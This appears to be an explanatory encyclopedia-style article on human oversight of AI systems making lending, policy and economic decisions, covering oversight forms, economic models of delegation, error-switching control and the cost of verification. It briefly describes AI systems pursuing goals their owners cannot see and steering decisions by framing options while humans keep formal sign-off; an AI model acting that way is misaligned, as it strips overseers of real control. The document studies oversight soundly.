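# Human oversight of AI systems that make financial, policy and economic management decisions

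## What is delegated and what human oversight means

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system, check what it produces, and can correct or stop it. Banks, companies and public agencies use AI systems to recommend or make decisions about money, such as who gets a loan, which tax returns an inspector opens, and what a shop charges. Some of these systems are statistical models that return a single score. Others are AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Legislators often respond by requiring a person to take part in the process, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. How much the person overseeing a system can change depends on which part of the decision the institution has delegated to it.

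### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a bakery asks its bank to lend it €40,000 to replace an oven. The bank has an AI system that uses the bakery's accounts and payment history to estimate how likely the business is to default.

The bank could have a loan officer decide after reading the accounts, perhaps phoning the owner, and looking at that score. Or the system could produce a finished decision (approve, at 8% over five years) with a page of reasons, and the decision would take effect only when the officer clicked "approve". Or the system could approve or decline by itself, issue the contract and release the money, while staff monitor the approval rate, the default rate and the number of complaints. Nobody at the bank would then read the bakery's file unless something went wrong.

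Similar arrangements already exist. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks whose models approve or decline requests for credit. It also describes a medium-sized commercial bank where a generative AI tool helps draft credit proposals for small firms, and human approvers then consider the proposals.

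A decision like the bakery's contains four jobs that a bank can delegate separately. Recommending means producing a score, a ranking or a proposal. Deciding means making the choice that binds the bank. Executing means carrying out that choice, for example by signing the contract and sending the money. Reviewing means looking at decisions afterwards, singly or in bulk, and changing the result or the rules. Separating deciding from executing is useful in practice. For AI agents that handle transactions, the Financial Stability Board's list of safeguards includes requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and barring agents from direct access to payment systems so that a person has to send the money.

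Decision authority is the right to make the final choice. Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, which a rule or contract assigns, from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually determines the result. The officer who clicks "approve" has formal authority over the bakery's loan. If that officer approves nearly every file without real review, which is called rubber-stamping, real authority has passed to the people who built the system and chose its settings. A high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful officer would also approve nearly every file if the system were excellent. The two cases differ in how the officer treats the files on which the system is wrong.

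A system that only produces scores can still have real authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of oversight, cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that makes no loans, and the ruling depended on how strongly lenders draw on its scores. The paper also distinguishes people who form their judgement independently of a machine from people who form it through the machine. A loan officer who reads the accounts before seeing the score gives the bank a second opinion, but one who reads them to find out why the score is low may not. The bank's procedures could describe both officers in the same words.

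### Which decisions

In finance, a card issuer raises or refuses a credit limit, a trading desk chooses when to sell a block of shares, and an insurer sets a premium or pays a claim. According to the Financial Stability Board, banks have adopted AI quickly for fraud detection and document handling but more cautiously for core front-office financial decisions. Trading firms have long let algorithms place orders, but the Board reports little evidence, in its draft, of generative AI trading fully on its own.

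In public policy, an agency decides whether a family keeps its housing benefit, a tax authority picks which returns to audit, a research council ranks grant applications, and ministry staff may use a language model to draft a rule. A working appeal matters more for a family that loses a benefit than for a bakery that is refused a loan, because the family usually has only one agency to deal with, while the bakery can try another bank.

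Economic management means running a firm or a whole economy. It includes setting prices in an online shop, choosing a supplier, dividing a city's budget and setting a central bank's interest rate. These decisions are made at very different speeds. A central bank's committee typically sets its rate about eight times a year and can debate each decision for days. A large retailer's software can change thousands of prices in those same days, too many for any committee to approve one by one.

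### The forms of oversight

The usual names for oversight arrangements describe where a person stands relative to a "loop", and writers apply them to quite different things. Baum and Laux instead ask whether the decision would take effect if the person did nothing. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement it would not, because a person must approve each decision first. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement it would, because the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. An older scale of automation levels treats two arrangements as neighbouring steps: the computer acts if a human approves, or it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. If the system recommends a loan to a bakery while the loan officer is off sick, the bakery waits under the approval rule but receives the money under the veto rule.

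The Financial Stability Board suggests that a human approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the strongest and slowest control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. Monitoring copes better with volume, but only someone watching live can stop a decision before it takes effect, while someone reading a weekly report can only change how the system treats later cases. For example, a bank that watches totals might notice in March that it has been refusing loans to sound bakeries since January, and lower the cut-off too late to help the bakeries it had already refused.

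In a human-in-command arrangement, people set the system's goals, limits and degree of autonomy but do not review individual decisions. The bank's credit committee might let the system lend up to €50,000, exclude some industries and cap the monthly total. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work where AI agents act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to react, though so far this is conjecture. Similarly, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put more weight on keeping overall accountability.

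The term "human-in-command" is ambiguous, though. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial. If the predictions cannot take effect without that researcher, the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. When a firm says that humans remain in command, it is worth checking whether anyone sees individual decisions.

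One system can combine several forms of oversight. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts act as a gate for the rules, approving each one before it goes live, but they could hardly do the same for the millions of payments the bank processes each day. The Board's final guidance, published in October, also allows for a mixture. Under it, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

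The person who approves an AI agent's actions is often the one who assigned its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how requests for approval blur the line between user and overseer. For example, a purchasing manager who wants an order sent by five o'clock must also judge whether the order makes sense.

A shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, lets people halt or restrict a whole system. A firm can disable a trading algorithm outright, or hand work back to people in stages. Handing work back requires people who can still do it, so a bank with no trained loan officers would have to stop lending if it switched off its AI system. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of the Board's final report, lists workforce deskilling as a risk.

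Contestability means that a person affected by a decision has the right and the practical means to have a human review it. For example, the bakery's owner can appeal and have an officer review the decision. Appeals involve someone with a strong reason to notice a mistake, but they miss loans that the bank should have refused, because nobody appeals against those. Applicants also have little basis for an appeal if they do not know that a system made the decision, or on what grounds.

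### When oversight is meaningful

Any of these forms of oversight can exist only on paper. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without examining what that human does. The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful when the people who carry it out have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

Ability means being able to recognise a bad decision in the time available. The tool that drafts credit proposals for small firms was over 80% accurate at extracting financial data, which could still leave many figures wrong. An approver who saw only the proposal, and not the original accounts, could not tell which ones. The time available can also be too short. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's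 grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was a design exercise with four groups, so it is better evidence of how such work feels than of how many errors reviewers miss.

An overseer lacks authority when they can spot an error but cannot act on it. For example, a branch employee sees that the system has confused the bakery with a bankrupt firm of the same name, but the software only lets the employee leave a comment, so the refusal stands.

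A lack of incentive is harder to see from outside. A loan officer may have the skill to judge a loan and the right to override the system's recommendation, but work at a bank that counts closed files per day. Overriding requires a memo, while agreeing takes one click. The officer is also held responsible if a loan defaults after an override, whereas blame for a recommended loan falls on the model. An officer who wants a promotion will therefore agree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats harm to an officer's career from overriding as a defect of authority. The line between authority and incentive is blurred, but the remedy here is to change how the bank measures its staff. The Financial Stability Board proposes performance metrics that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

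Faas and colleagues take a philosophical version of the test, with four conditions, from earlier work by Sterz and others. Epistemic access (knowing enough to recognise a risk) corresponds roughly to ability, causal power to authority, and fitting intentions to incentive. The fourth condition is self-control, which an exhausted overseer lacks. It seems useful to include when the work is watching a screen for rare mistakes.

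An overseer can meet all of these conditions and still make decisions worse by overriding a system that was right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on oversight, therefore calls oversight effective when it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

### Why institutions delegate

Institutions have good reasons to let a system decide, most obviously speed. Human review takes time for both the lender and the applicant. One insurer in the Financial Stability Board's draft receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment, and drafting one now takes about 45 seconds instead of one to three business days. Fewer hours of work also mean lower costs. A fixed model can apply the same standard to millions of customers, while tired loan officers are not always consistent. On many prediction tasks, a system is also more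 accurate than a person. Psychologists have compared statistical formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. A large regional bank reported that in 2022 its models identified over 95% of bad small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. Better prediction can also widen access to credit, because payment and cash-flow data may let a lender accept an applicant whom traditional methods would reject.

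The business figures come from firms describing their own systems, and the 95% means little without knowing how many sound borrowers the models also flagged. Accuracy also varies with the task. Another bank in the same draft built a machine-learning model for its trading business but kept its existing non-AI model because the new one did not consistently outperform it.

A case for human oversight therefore needs evidence on whether a human overseer improves on the decisions the system would make alone, and on whether institutions will keep an overseer once the system is faster and cheaper. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other. A bank may drop an officer who catches real errors because the salary exceeds the losses the bank avoids, especially when the errors mainly harm refused customers. It may also keep an officer who catches nothing, because the law requires a signature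 or someone has to take the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning from medicine that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when an opaque system fails.

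## Economic models of who should decide, the person or the machine

Economists have mostly approached this question as an owner or manager would, choosing between an employee and a machine to get the best results. Their models derive what a well-informed bank would do, given assumptions about how good its AI system is and how its loan officers respond to it. The models cannot show whether loan officers catch errors in practice. In one model, a bank loses money by installing a fairly good AI system, even though the system is free, because its officers then put less work into the loan files.

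### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent advances in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which means using known information to generate new information. A decision also needs judgment, which they define narrowly as working out what each action would be worth in each situation. Judgment takes time and effort, and in their model only people can exercise it.

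Their example is credit card fraud. A bank that is unsure whether a payment is fraudulent needs to know both how likely fraud is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If approving a fraudulent payment costs €500 and refusing a genuine one costs €20 in goodwill, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 3.8% chance of being fraudulent. For a customer who might leave after a refusal, at a cost of €50, the cut-off is about 9.1%. If the chance of fraud is 5%, the bank should refuse the first customer's payment and approve the second's, even though the prediction is the same.

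The formal model has a safe action with a known payoff S, and a risky action that pays either more (R) or less (r), depending on the situation. Take S = 5, R = 10 and r = 0, with two equally likely situations and a 40% chance in each that the risky action pays R. Someone with neither prediction nor judgment chooses the safe action and gets 5. Perfect prediction alone still gives 5, because the person knows the situation but not which action is better in it. Perfect judgment alone gives 5.8 on average, and the two together give 7. Judgment therefore adds 0.8 without prediction and 2 with it, so prediction makes judgment more valuable. The two can also become substitutes when a person judges very quickly, because that person will think through several situations in advance, and a prediction makes some of that thinking unnecessary.

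But the bank can also move judgment into software. Once it has worked out what a refusal costs for each type of customer, it can program those figures into its system. Agrawal and colleagues expect machines to take the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and many of the most unusual ones, where nobody can predict well enough to improve on a default rule and a machine can apply the default as well as anyone. They expect people to keep the cases in between. Better prediction at first brings people into more of those cases, but it also lets the firm study their judgments, such as how a skilled loan officer assesses unusual bakeries, and program them into the next version of the system.

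The assumption that only people can judge looked more plausible in 2019 than it does now. A bank can now ask a language model what it would cost to offend a long-standing customer and get an estimate with reasons. In empiricrafting's interview *avi goldfarb on prediction machines*, Goldfarb accepts that judgment sometimes becomes predictable. He argues that people still matter because goals, values and office politics are often implicit, unstable and hard to codify. His argument seems right for a central bank deciding how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation, but less convincing for a bank deciding whether to approve a €40,000 loan.

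People may also hand over decisions that they would have improved. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) derive this result formally in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Slides for a 2017 talk with the same title suggest that this happens because a person's judgment may get worse as the number of situations to monitor grows.

### Effort and authority

An older theory explains why a bank might give an officer the final say even when a machine is better informed. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) is the standard source for the distinction between formal and real authority. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information, so a manager with too many proposals to read may approve whatever a subordinate suggests. Giving the subordinate more authority encourages initiative, but the manager loses some control.

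*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory by giving the manager an AI system that gathers information at no extra cost. For the bakery's loan, the bank could offer various amounts and terms. One option is best for the bank and worth B to it. Another, perhaps a larger loan that pleases an old client, is best for the loan officer and worth b to them. Some options would be disastrous. Refusing the loan is worth zero to both the bank and the officer. Since nobody knows at first which option is which, both would rather refuse than pick blindly.

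Two numbers, α and β, measure how closely the bank's and the officer's interests agree. The bank gets a fraction α of B if the officer's favourite option goes ahead, and the officer gets a fraction β of b if the bank's favourite does. A value of 1 means full agreement.

The bank first announces whether the officer or the AI will decide. The officer then chooses an effort level e, which equals the officer's probability of learning what every option is worth and lowers the officer's payoff by g(e). The AI learns the same thing with probability E, and everyone knows E. The party without the decision reports what it has found, and the other party then chooses an option.

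If the officer decides, the payoffs to the bank and the officer are:

Bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

An informed officer picks the officer's favourite. An uninformed one follows the AI's recommendation if there is one, and otherwise refuses the loan. If the AI decides, the payoffs become:

Bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Now the bank gets its own favourite whenever the AI is informed, and the officer's findings matter only when it is not.

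The officer works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that extra effort, the conditions are:

If the officer decides: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

If the AI decides: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

Both right-hand sides shrink as E grows, so the officer puts in less effort as the AI improves. An officer with the final say relaxes because the AI offers a tolerable fallback, worth βb. An officer without the final say relaxes more, because careful work is wasted whenever the AI has its own answer. Athey and colleagues call this drop in effort falling "asleep at the wheel".

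### A worked case

Suppose B and b both equal 1, effort e costs e²/2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The officer then serves the bank's interests well but imperfectly. The officer's effort is 1 − 0.5E if the officer decides and 1 − E if the AI decides.

| AI's chance of learning the payoffs (E) | Effort if the officer decides | Bank's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
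| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | n/a | n/a |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.125 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without AI, the officer learns the payoffs for every application, and the bank gets 0.90. With an AI that is informed half the time, the officer learns the payoffs for only 75% of applications. The AI knows the payoffs for half of the rest, which leaves one application in eight where neither knows them. The bank's payoff falls to 0.80, or to 0.725 if it lets the AI decide.

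The two arrangements are equally good at E = 0.875, and above that, giving the AI authority is the better of the two. At that point the bank still gets slightly less than it did with no AI, and it gains from having the system only once E passes about 0.889. Having an officer decide with the AI's help, which many managers would choose first, is never the best of the three arrangements in this example.

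That last result depends on an unusually keen officer. With b halved to 0.5, the officer cares half as much about the outcome and, working alone, learns the payoffs only half the time. The bank then gets 0.45 without AI. An AI with E = 0.5 raises this to 0.65 if the officer decides and to about 0.61 if the AI does, so the officer with AI help is now the best choice. A mediocre system can hurt a bank most when its officers were already thorough.

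The threshold for handing authority to the machine stays at 0.875 when b changes, but it depends heavily on α, falling to about 0.67 if α is 0.8 and to 0.25 if α is 0.7. A bank that trusts its officers only slightly less should therefore hand over authority much earlier. No bank knows α to one decimal place, so the model is more useful for showing which parameters matter than for setting a threshold.

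All these figures follow from the payoff functions and effort conditions. The paper also gives a simplified test for when to favour the AI and a closing formula for the size of its advantage, but neither can be derived from those functions and conditions, and both give different answers. The model also leaves out performance pay, which a bank could use to keep an officer working without giving up control.

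### Four designs for an AI system

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has authority and by whether the organisation gains from improving them. Replacement AI decides alone and is worth improving until no person is needed. It requires E close to 1 and little bias. Augmentation AI advises a person who keeps the final say, and it is worth improving because doing so hardly changes the person's effort. This arrangement suits a fairly weak system and staff who share the organisation's aims. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications without making lending decisions.

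In the other two designs, the organisation deliberately chooses a worse system than it could have. In one, called Unreliable AI, the AI has authority but fails often enough that staff keep making an effort. This can make sense when staff have poor aims but respond strongly to incentives, and the organisation still needs them for cases the AI cannot handle.

Antagonistic AI leaves the decision to a person and recommends options that the person dislikes. Officers will read the file if they know that they will hate the AI's choice and that it will go ahead unless they find something better. In Miller's hiring version, managers who prefer people like themselves work with a system that does not share their bias. This gives the managers a reason to read every application, but they may use what they find to argue for the same people as before. If the firm lets the system overrule them, they lose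 the motivation to read.

A bank could hardly tell a refused customer that it had a more accurate model and chose not to use it. A less drastic option is to keep the more accurate model and limit which of its outputs staff see.

### Choosing which cases to automate

Many institutions can automate some cases and leave others to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a rule for dividing the cases when each decision is a yes or a no. The method requires an AI system with calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, the true answer is yes in 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7.

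If the AI assigns probability x to one of two answers, an automated decision that picks the likelier one will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who sees x before deciding will be right with some probability V(x), which the institution can measure by showing people values of x and counting correct answers. The institution should automate cases where V(x) is lower than automation's accuracy and give people those where it is higher. In the three economists' fact-checking task, people were right 62% of the time when x was 0.5, while automation would be right half the time. The rule gave people the cases with x between 0.33 and 0.69 and automated the rest.

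V(x) already includes everything the person does with the score, so the institution does not need to know whether its officers are lazy, overconfident or suspicious of computers. Economists call such a measure a sufficient statistic. The rule would never assign a case to the machine over a perfectly rational person, who could always copy the AI's answer and would depart from it only for good reason. In this model, the argument for automation therefore depends on people misusing the AI's advice or working less because of it.

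The institution must also decide how much of the AI's assessment to show. If the graph of V(x) curves upwards, people should see the exact score. If precise scores make people less attentive, the graph can have a hump, and the institution may do better by grouping some scores, for example by showing only a red, yellow or green light.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption fails when the person and the AI have closely related information. In an extreme example from the paper, their information is identical. A score of 0.5 might mean that this information favors neither answer, so the person can only guess and is right half the time. Alternatively, the system might deliberately show 0.5 in place of both "certainly yes" and "certainly no", which are equally common. The person then knows the answer every time from their own information,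 even though the score is the same.

In lending, the officer and the AI often read the same accounts, so their information overlaps. An officer who notices falling profits and then sees a low score may treat the score as a second piece of bad news, although it reflects the same fall. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this mistake, known as correlation neglect. It proves that once the AI is good enough, people who make the mistake do worse with AI help than the AI does alone. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the unaided person. People who combined the information correctly would always improve on the AI's performance alone.

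*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a similar analysis to advise institutions to hide the output of a weak AI, show it when the AI is moderately good, and automate the decision when the AI is strong. An institution can also raise the accuracy of the person and AI together by training the AI to supply what the person lacks, even if the AI alone becomes no more accurate. A bank, for example, might train a model to concentrate on payment patterns across thousands of firms and leave the conversation with the owner to the officer.

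An institution that has measured V(x) can estimate the effect of a better AI without running a new experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this in August 2026, replacing GPT-4o, the 2024 model in their original study, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of cases best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and people's advantage in the remaining cases was usually tiny. The gain from involving people, compared with automating everything, fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The estimate assumes that people would treat a given score from the newer model as they treated the same score from the older one. It is also based on members of the public checking statements drawn from Wikipedia, and an experienced loan officer might have a better V(x) for loans.

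### Taking back control after a run of errors

The fact-checking rule treats each case separately, which suits loan applications better than an AI agent running a long project. An agent's mistake can become the starting point for its next step. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give the example of a coding agent that misreads a failed test and edits the wrong file, producing a misleading result that distorts its next diagnosis. A purchasing agent with a wrong stock figure could similarly place one wrong order after another.

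The paper models such errors with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. Suppose an agent makes one fresh error a week and each error directly causes 0.8 more on average. The total, including all the knock-on errors, is then 1/(1 − 0.8), or five a week. If checking halves the knock-on effect to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7 a week, even though the agent makes as many fresh errors as before. In the paper's simulations, too, checking reduces only the knock-on effect.

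The supervisor can run the project in two modes. In one, a person chooses the actions with the AI's help and decides how much to check. In the other, the AI acts alone with a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor wants good results but weighs them against human time, checking, instability and each handover. Finding the best times to change modes is an optimal switching problem. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) also lets delegated authority change as evidence about the AI comes in. Yan and colleagues add that supervision itself may prevent later errors, so it can be worth continuing to check after a bad run even when the project looks healthy again.

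In one paper, a policy for switching control between a person and an AI was trained in a simulated project by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In a sample run, the policy pushed harder for a human takeover after a burst of incidents. During quiet spells, it reduced checking and moved towards handing control back. When the AI started in control, the policy's combined score was −93.6 (higher is better), against −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When a person started in control, it was −94.7, against −96.0 for keeping the person in charge.

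The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time if the knock-on effect was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 25% below normal to 25% above it cut the share of time people were in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover fees made whoever started in control more likely to stay there. A firm that overestimated what its staff cost, or underestimated how errors spread, could therefore follow the method correctly and still end up with almost no human control.

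Some evidence suggests that real agents' errors cluster. Yan and colleagues examined 163 sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face competing goals. In both sets, earlier errors helped predict later ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the held-out coding sessions contained only 52 incidents. The effect of human checking is an assumption of the simulator, and nobody has yet measured it in a business.

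The simulated supervisor also learns of every incident immediately. A real one might not discover a wrong supplier record until a month later, after errors have piled up, and the paper suggests that such delays could make steady supervision more valuable. The policy sets how likely a handover is in the next moment, so some time usually passes before control changes hands. A firm therefore still needs a kill switch for emergencies, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account.

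### What the models leave out

In the main version of the Athey model, an informed AI always picks what is best for the bank. If its choice is instead worth only 0.9 to the bank, the same as the officer's favourite, and the other numbers from the worked case stay the same, then at E = 0.95 the bank gets about 0.879 when the officer decides and 0.857 when the AI does. This reverses the ranking, and both figures are below the 0.90 that the bank had without AI. Athey and colleagues allow for a biased AI in an extension, but they assume the bank knows how large the bias is.

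In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare setting an AI system's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every circumstance. They conclude that we cannot be sure what AI agents are optimising, so a bank may well not know what its own system is optimising. Such a system can do harm even without the final say. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. For example, a loan officer cannot choose the best loan for the bakery if the system never shows it.

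The models also leave out how skills decay without practice. Officers in the Athey model choose their effort afresh and can work as well as ever whenever they have a reason to. In the worked case, an officer beside an AI with E = 0.95 and final authority makes an effort of 0.05. After a few years of that, a real officer would probably have forgotten how to judge a loan. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while weakening the skills those tasks need. Skill decay would strengthen the case for giving people regular decisions to make, including some that the machine could make better today. It would also weaken the case for the switching model, in which the human controller is reliable at every takeover.

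The models also leave out legal liability and the applicant's losses. They count payoffs only for the bank and the officer, so wrongly refusing a bakery's loan matters only as profit the bank did not make. Liability could change the officer's behaviour as well as the bank's. If officers are blamed only when they override the AI, its choice suits them better, so β rises and an officer with the final say puts in less effort. Hadfield and Koh treat the design of a legal system for AI agents as an open question for economists. The models also largely ignore the effort of checking, since Athey and colleagues assume that each side can verify the other's report effortlessly.

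Legitimacy is harder to include in a payoff function. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a society may prefer people to make final decisions, and they work out the best design under that restriction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they predict 83.0% accuracy if people decide every case after seeing the AI's scores, against 86.4% if the AI decides every case. Their method can estimate how much accuracy a society would lose by following its preference, but not whether that loss is acceptable. If housing benefit decisions followed the same pattern, having an official make every decision would mean about three more wrong decisions in every hundred, and some families might reasonably prefer the machine.

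## The cost of checking AI decisions

Checking AI decisions takes staff time, though most of the models above treat it as free. The time needed grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a large American bank has AI agents that make 20,000 decisions a day about card limits, small loans and disputed payments. If a person needs six minutes to review one decision, reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people working eight hours each.

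The bank could review a random 5% of decisions instead, which would take 12 or 13 people. If the agents get 1% of decisions wrong, they make 200 errors a day, and the sample contains about 10 of them. Reviewers who recognise 60% of the errors they see would correct six, leaving 194 uncorrected.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for how much review a quality target requires:

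Minimum share to review = (target accuracy − system's accuracy) ÷ (system's error rate × share of errors caught)

To halve its errors, the bank must raise accuracy from 99% to 99.5%. If its reviewers catch 60% of errors, they must check 83% of decisions, which takes 208 people. Azevedo's own example is a much weaker system that is right 55% of the time. To raise its accuracy to 80%, reviewers who catch 65% of errors must check 85% of its output.

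### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a decision is worth the money when:

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of the review

At $60 an hour, six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $6. If an AI system makes errors in 1% of decisions and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the review pays only if an error would cost the bank more than $1,000. If a better system makes errors in 0.1% of decisions, the threshold rises to $10,000. The bank therefore has less financial reason to keep reviewers as the system becomes more reliable, even if they are as good as before.

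A small improvement in an AI system can make a bank stop checking its decisions. Suppose each error costs $1,200. At an error rate of 1%, a review saves $7.20 on average, so the bank reviews everything, catches 120 of the 200 daily errors and lets 80 through. If the error rate falls to 0.8%, a review saves only $5.76, less than the review costs, and the bank stops. All 160 errors now get through, twice as many as before the system improved. The bank still gains if it pays for the errors itself, because it saves more on reviewers than it loses to the extra errors, but customers are worse off if they have to pay. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) proves that such jumps are a general feature of costly checking. A small change in a worker's or a system's ability can move a task from no delegation to checked delegation, or from checked to unchecked delegation.

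The rule can overstate the benefit of review because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If the bank's reviewers changed 1% of the 19,800 correct decisions, they would create 198 errors while fixing 120.

The rule undervalues reviews in another way, because it works with averages and some losses are rare but very large. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a decision that could cost $5 million justifies spending up to $3,000 on review. Errors can also share a cause. A system that averages 20 errors a day might make none for 99 days and then 2,000 on the day a data feed fails. The first 50 files reviewed that day would contain about five errors, and tracing their cause could prevent most of the rest. Under the rule, a review's value includes only the error in the file under review. Some shared failures also affect many organizations at once. *AI Misalignment and the Limits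 of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites a study of a single faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike, after which researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined.

A bank can use the rule only if it knows its system's true error rate, which review can hide. In one of Azevedo's examples, a system is right two-thirds of the time, but its output looks 90% accurate after reviewers correct 70% of its errors. A manager who sees only the 90% figure may decide that the reviewers are unnecessary. The bank can avoid this mistake by measuring the system's accuracy before anyone corrects its answers.

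### Two costs and four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this problem. They argue that as AI becomes able to do most work, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check it. Their model compares two costs for every task:

Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

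Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The first cost falls as computers improve and firms collect more data. The second, the cost of verification, depends on the reviewer and on feedback delay, which is the time until a decision is known to be right or wrong. That delay is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But experts also charge more, and if a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

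Taken literally, the formula makes a three-year loan 36 times as costly to verify as a card dispute that settles in a month, although a loan officer doesn't need 36 times as long to read the file. Catalini and colleagues justify the figure by including the time the reviewer remains responsible for any undiscovered error. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking tasks by risk than for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

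A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for it. These two tests divide work into four zones. The banking examples in the table are illustrative.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching payments to invoices |
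| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Approving thousands of small long-term loans |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Persuading a late payer to settle this week |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which industries to back for a decade |

Suppose that out of 100 equally important tasks, 70 are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to verify and 40 are both. The verifiable share is then 40%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify, or 20 points. The runaway risk zone is larger, with 30 tasks that are cheap to automate but not affordable to verify. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 10 artisan tasks, which people can affordably check but no machine is doing. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative even while risky tasks remain, so the number of tasks in the risk zone is the better figure to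 watch. They expect it to grow, since computing power can expand much faster than the number of experienced people.

### Where overseers come from

The number of experienced people might also shrink. In the model, experience grows with routine work and simulated practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run:

Experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of loss

If staff spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 5 units. If automation cuts routine work to a tenth of their time, it settles at 1. With wages unchanged, everything costs five times as much to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". A bank that automates simple loans saves money now, but in fifteen years it may have nobody who learned enough from simple loans to judge difficult ones.

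Senior staff face a different problem, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". A loan officer who corrects an AI agent's assessments of seasonal businesses earns a wage, but the corrections help train the officer's replacement. Refusing to help achieves little, because another expert can sell the bank the same knowledge. Losing these officers hurts the bank when a new kind of case arises that the agent has not seen and the remaining staff have too little experience to judge. The loss may not matter to the bank for seasonal businesses, if the agent has learned to judge them well.

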